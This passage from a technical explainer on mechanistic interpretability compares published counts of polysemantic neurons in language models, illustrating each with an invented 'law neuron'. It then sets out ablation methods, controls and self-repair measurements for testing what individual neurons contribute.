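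This last result is less decisive than it looks. The toy model of superposition also merged related features when it had very few dimensions to represent them. Superposition should mainly affect rare features, and curves are common in photographs. ImageNet has only 1,000 categories, far fewer than the names and facts a language model stores, so a vision model could avoid superposition that a language model needs.

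For language models, the essay relies on individual examples and preliminary audits, which include an estimate that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata calls it an informal essay and a working hypothesis, and says that only small sets of neurons were examined more closely. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Cammarata acknowledged that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Tigges and colleagues, whose companion paper studies a language model more systematically, accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

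People can also find a plausible chain between almost any two things. Gao illustrates growth with a neuron that begins with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. But rapeseed and broccoli are closely related plants, so someone could justify the same pairing by botany instead. A proposed chain is convincing only if its steps appear in order in copies of the model saved during training. It would also help to show people a mix of real and random pairs of examples, without saying which are which, and see whether they explain the random pairs just as easily.

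### Unrelated inputs with the same output

A neuron can only ever add or subtract one vector, so training makes it fire wherever that vector helps. Suppose that a neuron has activation a and output vector w_out, that r is the residual stream it adds to, and that L is the prediction loss. The effect of a slightly higher activation on the loss is

∂L/∂a = w_out · ∂L/∂r

When this is negative, firing more would improve the prediction, so training shifts the neuron's input weights to make it fire more in that context. The formula doesn't include the subject of the text, so training can make the neuron fire in two contexts that share only the next token, like the two prompts with the answer "John".

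Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to have unrelated functions. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the next word was "boat". The tool used to evaluate the neuron had not detected this because it used only the preceding text.

A neuron that promotes "and" as the next word could fire on both legal terms and punctuation. Legal English has many fixed pairs, such as "null and void", "cease and desist" and "terms and conditions", and the semicolon before the last item of a list is usually followed by "and". If the neuron fired on "null", "cease" and semicolons, a list of its strongest activations would look like a mixture of law and punctuation.

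A neuron's output vector can raise the logits of thousands of tokens, so it is easy to see a common output where there isn't one. The neurons for periods that Gurnee and colleagues studied raised the logits of most capitalized words, so two unrelated contexts could share some of those words. A fairer test would check whether the neuron raises the tokens that actually follow in both contexts more than it raises those that follow in random text.

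Many neurons also act mainly on later layers rather than directly on the next token. Tigges and colleagues therefore extend the idea from shared tokens to shared roles. They trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and how later ones use its output, and they treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. This can explain why responding to a mixture of inputs is useful, but it doesn't make the inputs any more alike, so the neuron for "John" is still polysemantic by a definition based on inputs alone.

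### Word forms before meanings

In the first layers, a neuron may respond to every use of a word because the model has not yet disambiguated it. This could explain many neurons that appear to mix features. Ait Hou and Hwa examined neurons that a standard score had labeled polysemantic. About 57 percent of the pairs of inputs that activated these neurons shared a word form, though all of the inputs contained ambiguous words.

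Many tokens are only pieces of words, and *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) gives this as one reason why activations carry several meanings. The same piece can appear in unrelated words, and the model has to combine it with neighboring tokens before it can represent either word.

Punctuation marks are ambiguous too. A period can end a sentence, but it also appears in case names such as "Roe v. Wade" and in references to statutes such as "42 U.S.C. 1983". A neuron in an early layer that responds to periods would fire on all of these. If the examples that activate it most strongly came from legal citations, which contain many periods, a reader might conclude that it responds to both law and the ends of sentences. This ambiguity would not explain a neuron that also fires on "plaintiff", which contains no period.

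Superposition could also explain the mixing in early layers. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, summarizes the work of Gurnee and colleagues as showing that early layers represent many features in superposition, while middle layers have neurons dedicated to higher-level features. Superposition and shared word form both predict more mixing in early layers, so depth alone cannot decide between them. Neurons that respond to phrases are more informative. If a neuron fires on both "social security" and phrases that share no word or word piece with it, shared form cannot be the reason. Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for word form and found that it can't account for most mixed neurons.

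### Telling the explanations apart

A list of what a neuron responds to does not explain why it responds that way. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, establishing superposition also requires showing that the features' directions are not perpendicular and that a specified method can recover the features. To establish the stronger claim that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, a researcher has to recover more features than there are neurons. Labels for individual neurons are not enough to establish either claim.

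The table gives what each explanation predicts for a neuron that responds to two features. A real neuron may have more than one cause.

| Test | Superposition | Chance at the start | Growth | Same output | Word form first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the features occur together? | Seldom | Seldom | Often, or through examples in between | Not necessarily | They share a word, word piece or mark |
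| What does the neuron write? | A mixture, or one feature per sign | A mixture, or one feature per sign | Something that suits all the related uses | Tokens that fit both contexts | Information about the word or mark itself |
| How does it develop over training checkpoints? | The second feature appears without steps in between | Both features appear early | One use appears first, then its neighbors | Uses appear in any order, with the same next token | The response to form appears first |
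| What happens with another random seed? | Mostly different pairs | Different pairs | Similar groupings | Similar groupings | Similar groupings |
| What happens in a wider model? | Sharing fades once there is enough room | Sharing declines gradually | The neuron splits into narrower, related ones | The grouping may remain | Little changes |

The first two tests narrow the possible explanations for the invented law neuron. The legal feature is present on 20 percent of semicolons but only 1.1 percent of all tokens, so the two features occur together about 18 times as often as they would by chance. That counts against both superposition and a chance collision. The neuron promotes "court" and "however", which suit different contexts, so a common output is also an unlikely explanation. Growth or a single feature for legal drafting fits better, and the training history could help decide between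 them.

Checkpoints make that history available for some open models, including Pythia. Comparing seeds is harder, because few neurons have a close counterpart in a copy of the model trained from another seed. A researcher can instead count how many neurons in each copy respond to the same combination. Suppose 2 percent of the neurons in a layer respond to law and 3 percent to semicolons. If the two were independent, about 7 neurons in a layer of 12,288 would respond to both. Finding 50 in every copy would mean that chance alone does not explain the overlap.

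The last test would ideally compare models that differ only in width, as Cammarata's vision experiments did, but released language models of different sizes usually differ in depth as well. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous research group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models therefore use more neurons at once, and these neurons could be more specialized, as growth predicts, but counting them cannot show whether they are.

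Mixture-of-experts models complicate the comparison further because a router sends each token to only a few of the groups of neurons in a layer. A neuron may therefore look selective because the router has already sorted its inputs. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two such models with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. A fair test of width would have to give neurons in both models the same range of tokens.

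## Counting how many neurons are mixed

Published estimates of how many neurons are mixed range from most of them to almost none. In 2023, the typical neuron in a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles in a much larger model have one main function. A month later, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons almost never add two unrelated concepts at once. These figures are hard to compare because the researchers counted different things, studied different models, and used different thresholds for strong activations. A neuron that responds to both law and semicolons would count as mixed in some of these studies but not in others.

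### A median score of zero

The 2023 score comes from the one-layer model with 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues used to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In a blinded test, Adam Jermyn, one of the team, formed a hypothesis about what each neuron or SAE feature in a sample represented and rated the hypothesis on this scale.

| What he rated | Points |
|---|---|
| His confidence in the hypothesis | 0–3 |
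| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens with raised logits fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether the raised tokens that fit stood apart in size from those that didn't | 0–1 |
| How specific the hypothesis was | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, not 15, because the fourth question doesn't apply when all the raised tokens fit. To avoid judging neurons by their strongest activations alone, the group divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal bands and scored each band separately.

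The median neuron scored 0, and the median band of an SAE feature scored 12. Scoring was slow and covered only 412 bands from 162 neurons and features. Features also did better on an automated test of outputs, though by a smaller margin. Anthropic's model Claude read a description of when a neuron or feature fires and predicted which tokens it promotes. Claude was right 58 percent of the time for neurons and 74 percent for features, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

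A score of 0 means that Jermyn could form no hypothesis about a neuron, not that the neuron was found to respond to several features. The invented law neuron would have scored higher. Its activations of 1.95, 3 and 5 fall into three of the 11 bands, and the lowest of these contains only semicolons outside legal text. The hypothesis "law" would fail in that band, but "law or semicolons" would fit all three and lose points only for being less specific. At least half of the sampled neurons were therefore harder to interpret than a simple mixture of two features.

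The model was also so small that mixing features could lower its loss. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model must split its prediction among three tokens whenever A is absent, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model must always split its prediction between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though no features are in superposition. With three neurons, the model could use one each for A, B and C and predict D's token when none fires, so mixing would no longer help.

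### Ninety percent with one main job

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. These groups add up to about 100 percent, which leaves almost no room for a neuron with two clear but unrelated jobs. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

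"One main job" is a broad category that includes neurons with "small related offshoots". A neuron that started with one use and expanded to related ones would usually qualify. In 2023, OpenAI's most generous measure put the share of interpretable neurons at 1.7 percent. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but the definition also changed, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent doesn't measure how much more interpretable neurons have become. Measuring that would require scoring old and new models by the same rules.

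Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the layer, on what counts as "one thing", and especially on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with him, and the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata examined small sets of neurons more closely and found that, judging by strong activations, about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures. This standard is looser than having one job, because a neuron with two related jobs also meets it. Cammarata included an overall number partly because early readers of the essay felt lost without one, but considers it more important to know why two things share a neuron.

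### Where the cutoff falls

One way to decide which activations are strong is to rank a neuron's activations over many tokens and keep a fixed percentage from the top. Another is to keep all activations above some fraction of the neuron's maximum. Cammarata discusses both and is wary of applying one standard to all neurons.

Whether the invented law neuron counts as mixed depends on this choice. It fires on 150 of every 10,000 tokens, and 40 of those 150 are semicolons outside legal text.

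| Activations that count | Firings included per 10,000 tokens | Semicolons outside legal text |
|---|---|---|
| All firings | 150 | 40 |
| Strongest 3 percent of tokens | 150 | 40 |
| Strongest 1 percent of tokens | 100 | 0 |
| At least half the maximum | 110 | 0 |

All four rows describe the same neuron at different cutoffs. It fires on only 1.5 percent of tokens, so the strongest 3 percent include every token on which it fires. With either of the last two cutoffs, only legal text remains, and the neuron appears to serve only one function.

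A cutoff is easier to defend if the activations below it have little effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues provide some evidence of this in the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, which they published on November 10, 2026.

### How many activations a model can lose

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router picks groups of neurons, called experts, to process each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 of these neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. They did not alter the shared expert, an additional group of neurons that processes every token.

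Doing this in every layer raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. If the loss had been 2, for example, perplexity would have risen from about 7.4 to 7.8. Earlier work had suggested that few neurons matter for a given prediction. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computations as SAE features.

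The 92.2 percent figure depends on which neurons one counts. The research group inneratom-ai calculated that, with the shared expert included, Tigges and colleagues had kept about 18 percent of the active neurons rather than 7.8 percent. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to keep the rise in loss within the same limit. The model can still lose most of its activations by either count.

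A neuron can be both sparse and mixed. The invented law neuron is inactive on nearly all tokens, yet it responds to both law and semicolons. A test that removes weak activations shows that few neurons matter for each token. This makes the model easier to study, but the test can't show how many different things each of those neurons responds to.

### Grouping a neuron's roles into modes

To count a neuron's computational roles, Tigges and colleagues used their method to trace, in each context, which neurons drive it and which use its output. They called each trace a subcircuit and clustered similar subcircuits into "modes", each of which represents one role.

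Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that was "overwhelmingly causally significant". The rest had a few modes. Neurons influenced later layers mostly when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so the result mainly concerns these extreme activations.

Whether the invented law neuron has one mode or two would depend on the earlier neurons that activate it and the later neurons that use its output. Suppose legal terms activate it through early neurons for legal vocabulary, and later neurons use its output to predict "court". If semicolons activate it through punctuation neurons, and different later neurons use its output to predict "however", it has two modes. If the same later neurons use its output in both cases, the subcircuits are more alike, and the clustering might merge them into one mode.

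Even with two modes, the neuron might not count as seriously mixed. Per 10,000 tokens, its activation totals 300 on legal terms, 50 on semicolons that close a legal clause, and 78 on other semicolons. If total activation is a fair guide to the neuron's effect, the first two categories, which are both legal text, account for 82 percent of that effect. A researcher could describe the neuron as having one dominant mode or two modes, depending on what share they consider overwhelming.

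One of Tigges and colleagues' real examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado". The link could be one of meaning, since tornadoes occur in Colorado, or of word form, since both words end in "ado". Counting modes does not distinguish between these two kinds of link.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, also divide a neuron's behavior into modes, but by meaning. Their system breaks a neuron's activations into simple semantic components, clusters these, and revises a description of each cluster by checking it against the neuron's activations. They report that this uncovers hidden polysemanticity. Two passages about different subjects would belong to different modes even if the model used the neuron in the same way for both. The invented law neuron would almost certainly have two modes by this method. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether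 the same neuron is mixed without either making a mistake.

### What the descriptions can predict

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In one, the detection test, a judge model read a neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.

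That is a fairly easy comparison. Someone who knows only that a neuron responds to law can tell a court ruling from a random web page, but may not be able to tell which legal texts activate it. The result may also look less impressive in ordinary text, where strong firing is rare. Suppose the neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 100, and the judge misses 5 percent of those passages and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so the neuron would fire strongly in only 16 percent of the flagged passages.

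The detection score also can't show that a neuron responds to only one concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a feature with five unrelated concepts can score as well as a feature with one, as long as the description lists all five. Features that fire frequently have an advantage, because the model writing the description gets more examples of them and can cover more of their concepts. The same problem affects neurons. "Fires on legal terms and on semicolons" would be an excellent description of the invented law neuron, but its accuracy wouldn't be evidence that the neuron is unmixed.

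A second test used the description to simulate the neuron's activation on each token where it fires strongly. Ablating a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and substituting the simulated activations should repair some of the damage. The simulations repaired 73 percent of what the researchers considered repairable. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was repairable, the simulation would have recovered about 0.006. This test is more demanding than detection because the rest of the model has to be able to use the simulated values. However, it leaves more than a quarter of the repairable damage unexplained and covers only strong activations.

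In a third test, agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens did. This shows that a description can identify something that drives the neuron, even beyond the examples it came from, but the neuron may also respond to things the description leaves out.

Tigges and colleagues conclude only that a short description can cover a neuron's important firings, "not that every neuron means one thing".

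### Counting what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap counted mixtures in what neurons contribute to the model's output, rather than in what makes them fire. They interpreted neurons' output vectors with a tool they call the J-lens, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

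Their example is the "John" neuron, which helps the model name both a password cracker and the author of a Gospel. Choi and colleagues' automatic description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron is clearly mixed if judged by its inputs, but its output serves a single function, which is to supply a name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier studies had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, so the same vector might mean different things in layers 10 and 20. A stable meaning makes it more reasonable to name a neuron by its output, even though later layers may use that output in several ways.

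Mixtures are rarer in this count than they would be in a count of inputs, for three reasons. First, a neuron that fires on ten unrelated subjects counts as unmixed if it helps to predict the same word in all of them. Second, a gated neuron can add its output vector on one subject and subtract it on another. If the two directions represent unrelated concepts, the neuron has two functions but never performs both at once. Third, the count measures the share of cases, not of neurons. If 5 percent of neurons were mixed, but each fired only a fifth as often as other neurons, they would account for about 1 percent of firings.

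The invented law neuron adds to "court" and "however" every time it fires, so it would count as mixed if the researcher treats these as two unrelated concepts. But "however" is a connecting word with little subject matter, so someone looking for concepts in the output vector might label the neuron "court" and ignore "however". A count of concepts can therefore underestimate how often neurons mix meaning with syntax.

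### Larger models use more neurons per token

On November 28, inneratom-ai published its study of 23 open models as a reply to Goodfire. The group pointed out that the sparsity figures in Tigges and colleagues' paper all came from one model. The 23 models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense (without a router) and six were mixtures of experts.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them, to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent. One would expect the smaller share if larger models were cleaner.

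| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the total number of neurons grew 36-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the share needed to explain a single prediction fell by less than half. Explaining one prediction of the largest model would still mean considering 286,000 neurons, even if each had one clear job. This is a serious practical problem for studying models neuron by neuron, but it is weaker evidence against Cammarata's 90 percent, which is about jobs per neuron rather than neurons per token. The group says it is preparing a labeling study to test the 90 percent directly.

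They found that a router can make neurons look selective by sorting the tokens before they reach the neurons. This might also affect Tigges and colleagues' results, but inneratom-ai had not yet checked for it in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The effect may be smaller in that model because its choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

Counting groups of neurons that work together also reduces the number of things to explain. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10 million prompts and recorded the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the predicted next token. An algorithm then put neurons that kept appearing together into groups of up to 128.

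To test a group of neurons on new prompts, the researchers first ablated it, which should change the prediction. They then kept the group and ablated nearly all the other neurons in the same layers, which should leave the prediction mostly intact. They measured changes in the next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Ablating these six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. For the second test, the researchers also kept four neurons that ranked among the most influential on more than 20 percent of prompts. Ablating the remaining 86,006 neurons in the six layers gave a median of 0.053.

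At least one group passed these tests for at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts. The share fell to 3.3 percent when the researchers required a group to account for at least 12 layers. Many of the groups handle form, such as plural endings, adverbs in "-ly" and closing parentheses. The other prompts, about 90 percent, may depend on computations that involve too many neurons, or the method may have missed the right groups. Either way, the 10.3 percent figure is compatible with most neurons having one main job. Removing any one of the six "an" neurons does almost no damage, so researchers could label one correctly and still learn little about what the model loses without it.

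### The text used in the tests

All of these counts also depend on the text the researchers ran through the model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, raises this objection to Goodfire's results. One original reason for interpreting models was to anticipate harmful behavior nobody had yet seen. An explanation that works on familiar text is of limited use for this, and the post suggests asking whether such an explanation predicts the model's behavior any better than reading the prompt would.

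The post lists several kinds of text it would like to see tested:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- random words strung together
- "glitch tokens", which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers give special weight in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

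A change of corpus can also affect the count. A researcher who studied the invented law neuron only on recipes would find just its semicolon mode, while one who used only contracts would find just its law mode. Percentile cutoffs also change with the corpus, because they depend on how each activation ranks against the others in the same sample.

The post identifies a gap in the evidence but gives no example in which Goodfire's descriptions fail. Tigges and colleagues' agents partly addressed this gap by writing new text to activate neurons. But the agents wrote it to match the descriptions, so it was unlikely to reveal behavior that the descriptions had missed.

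### The same neuron under each count

The last column of the table applies each count to the invented law neuron, which fires on legal terms and on all semicolons.

| What the researchers counted | Model | Activations considered | Result | Would the law neuron count as mixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of one hypothesis to a neuron's activations (Bricken and colleagues) | One-layer model with 512 neurons | Evenly spaced bands from zero to the maximum | Median score of 0 out of 14 | Probably, since "law" fails in one band |
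| Jobs per neuron pole (Cammarata) | Qwen3-32B | Mainly strong ones, with no single cutoff | About 90% have one main job | Perhaps not, if semicolons count as an offshoot or fall below the cutoff |
| Activations the model can lose (Tigges and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Strongest 320 of 4,096 expert neurons on each token | Loss rises by 2.9% | The test doesn't address this |
| Computational roles per neuron (Tigges and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Mainly above the 97th or below the 3rd percentile | Most have one mode or one dominant mode | Only if law and semicolons involve different subcircuits |
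| Unrelated concepts added at once (Shone and Dunlap) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the main example | Sampled cases | About 1% or fewer | Yes, if "court" and "however" count as unrelated concepts |
| Neurons needed per token (inneratom-ai) | 23 open models | Strongest on each token | 14,000 to 286,000 in Gemma 3 | The test doesn't address this |
| Prompts partly explained by a small group of neurons (Shilov and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Five most influential neurons per layer, whatever their activation | 10.3% of prompts | The test doesn't address this |

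## Running an ablation and measuring coherence

Counting a neuron's roles does not reveal what the model would lose without it. To find out, a researcher ablates the neuron and compares the model's outputs on the same text before and after. If a is the normal activation, a' the replacement and w_out the output vector, the ablation changes the residual stream by

(a' − a) w_out

and every later layer then works from the changed stream. The researcher has to choose the replacement value, the tokens and neurons to ablate, the controls and the measure of damage. Each of these choices can decide whether the neuron seems important.

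### Choosing the replacement value

| Ablation | Replacement a' | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What changes if the neuron adds nothing? |
| Mean | The average of a over some reference texts | What changes if the neuron stops distinguishing between these texts? |
| Resampled | The neuron's activation on another text, drawn at random | What changes if the neuron responds to the wrong text? |
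| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How much does the model need what the neuron conveys about the text? |
| One sign | max(a, 0) or min(a, 0) | What do the negative, or the positive, activations contribute? |

Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. In a given context, the neuron may never take it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to calculate how far off it can be. They compare a neuron's activations on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let m be the midpoint of the two activations, and Δ the second activation minus the first. Replacing the first activation with a value v then amounts to a "dose" of

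λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the prompts by setting the activation to their midpoint, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its activation on the other prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement is then a dose of −3. This pushes the neuron three times as far from the midpoint as the false statement does, rather than removing the signal.

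Mean ablation usually stays closer to normal values, but it keeps the neuron's average contribution. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the reference texts and preserves whatever is constant, such as generic grammar processing. This can mislead anyone studying a neuron that responds to both meaning and syntax. The invented law neuron has an average activation of 0.043 over all tokens, so mean ablation with that average is almost the same as zero ablation. Its average over semicolons, however, is 2.56. Using that average at a semicolon in a recipe would raise the activation from 1.95 to 2.56 and make "however" slightly more likely, even though the ablation was meant to remove the neuron's effect.

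Resampled ablation inserts only values that the neuron takes on real text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) stress that it differs from mean ablation, which inserts the average activation, because it averages the effects of many separate replacements. The results are noisy, so the method needs a fair number of draws. A draw can also insert a false signal. For the law neuron, 98.5 percent of draws from ordinary text would be zero, but 1 percent would be 3.00 and would add a legal signal to a recipe.

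In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call this kind of error "spoofing" and distinguish it from "deletion", the loss of information that the model needed. They minimize spoofing by using the constant replacement that does the least damage. No replacement chosen without regard to the text can do better on average, because it is a mixture of constants, none of which beats the best one. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 percent as much as mean ablation, and 18 percent as much as resampled ablation. Most of these components' apparent importance under the other methods therefore came from the replacement value. The components were attention heads and whole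 MLP blocks, so the percentages may differ for neurons.

Zero ablation can be less disruptive than mean ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found it significantly less damaging in image classifiers, and *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that it gives more stable results in models that score other models' answers. A neuron whose activations form separate clusters may never take its mean value, and *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using its most common value instead. It is safest to run at least two kinds of ablation and distrust an effect that appears with only one.

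Ablating one sign requires care with gated neurons. Kong and colleagues changed the value z just before the nonlinear function:

z' = max(z, 0)

In a gated neuron, z is the gate value, so this fully closes a gate that was slightly open on the negative side. It doesn't change the strongest negative activations, which come from the up value. Removing those requires applying max(a, 0) to the finished activation. Kong and colleagues also tried reversing the sign of the small outputs from negative gate values while keeping their size. This did even more harm than removing them, which suggests that the sign of the output matters and not just its size.

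### Choosing the tokens and the neurons

Ablating a neuron at one token, as Ait Hou and Hwa did at the ambiguous word, measures the effect of its activation at that token. Except in the last layer, attention can carry the change to later tokens, so the damage may appear several words later. Ablating the neuron at every token measures its whole contribution to a text, and is the natural choice when the model is generating. But small errors can then accumulate, and the total effect doesn't show where the neuron mattered.

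A single neuron often has too small an effect to measure, or has others that do the same job, like each of the six "an" neurons. Ablating the whole group reveals its role, but says little about the individual members. To see whether two neurons A and B back each other up, a researcher can ablate them separately and together, and calculate

interaction = damage(A and B) − damage(A) − damage(B)

If either neuron can do the job alone, both separate effects are near zero and the interaction is large.

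The researcher should also choose the neurons on one set of texts and test them on another, because some neurons will look selective by chance. Kryvosheieva and colleagues chose their units on 500 pairs of sentences for each grammatical contrast and measured accuracy on the other 500.

### Controls for general damage

Ablating any set of neurons may make a model worse, so a drop in grammar means little without a comparison. The usual control is to ablate an equal number of random neurons in the same layers, since some layers are more sensitive to ablation than others. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compared 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons in Pythia-160M with random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer, and repeated the draw five times.

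This comparison can depend heavily on the type of ablation. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues set 1 percent of units to zero, accuracy on grammar fell by 7.6 percentage points for the chosen units and 1.7 for random ones. With mean ablation, the drops were 7.9 and 5.8. The set size mattered too: zeroing 5 percent of units cost 15.2 points for the chosen units and 12.7 for random ones. The chosen units always did more damage, but how special they seemed depended on the method. (These units are coordinates of the residual stream, where random choices may do more harm than random neurons would.)

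Random neurons may also be a poor match because most of them barely activate. If the target neurons have large activations, removing them changes the residual stream more, whatever they represent. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports a similar problem in a small model with 51 million parameters. When the researchers increased an already unusually large coordinate of the residual stream, the model counteracted the change more strongly than it did for a random coordinate. The difference largely disappeared when they compared changes that affected the overall size of the residual stream equally, so most of it did not come from regulation of that particular coordinate. For an ablation, the researcher can pick control neurons with similar activations on the test text and output vectors of similar length.

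Even neurons matched in this way may matter less to the model overall than the target neurons do. A third control therefore adds neurons to the comparison set until ablating it raises perplexity as much as ablating the target set does. The invented results below show why this control is needed.

| Neurons ablated | Perplexity | Accuracy on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 82% |
| 100 target neurons | 20 | 72% |
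| 100 random neurons | 10.2 | 82% |
| 3,000 other neurons, first possible result | 20 | 72% |
| 3,000 other neurons, second possible result | 20 | 81% |

Only the second possible result would be evidence of a special role in grammar for the target neurons, although the first three rows seem to show that these neurons support grammar. In the first possible result, any damage of this size lowers the score by ten points, so the target neurons are important but not specifically grammatical.

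Kong and colleagues used this control for neurons whose pre-activations deviate most from a bell curve. They ablated the top 1 percent of these neurons in each layer, then separately ablated the neurons that deviate least, adding more until perplexity on Wikipedia text matched. Depending on the model, this took between 20 and 50 percent of all neurons. Matching perplexity equalizes only the average damage over that text. Ablating the larger set may have mostly removed knowledge of facts, for example, so the researcher should also test abilities other than grammar.

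### How later layers can hide a loss

A neuron may have a role even if ablating it has little effect, because other parts of the model may make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts about facts. They ablated one attention layer at a time and recorded how much later layers changed their contributions to the predicted token's logit. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Part of this came from other attention layers that contributed more, and the rest came from MLP blocks that normally lower that logit and now lowered it less.

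To measure self-repair, a researcher compares an ablated component's direct effect on the logit of the correct token with the change that actually occurs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a component adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single attention heads in many models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

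Some of it comes from plain arithmetic. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S' is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

If the correct logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S' is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. In Rushing and Nanda's experiments, this rescaling made up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation tended to change the scale the most, which is one reason they advise against it.

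Neurons can also compensate for an ablated component. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to it subtracts 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair, although which ones varied between prompts.

They concluded that self-repair is too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one, and that the opposition is already there before the ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal that decided the answer. The researchers weakened this signal by degrees and measured how much 81 later neurons and similar directions each contributed to the correct answer. The contribution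 E closely followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

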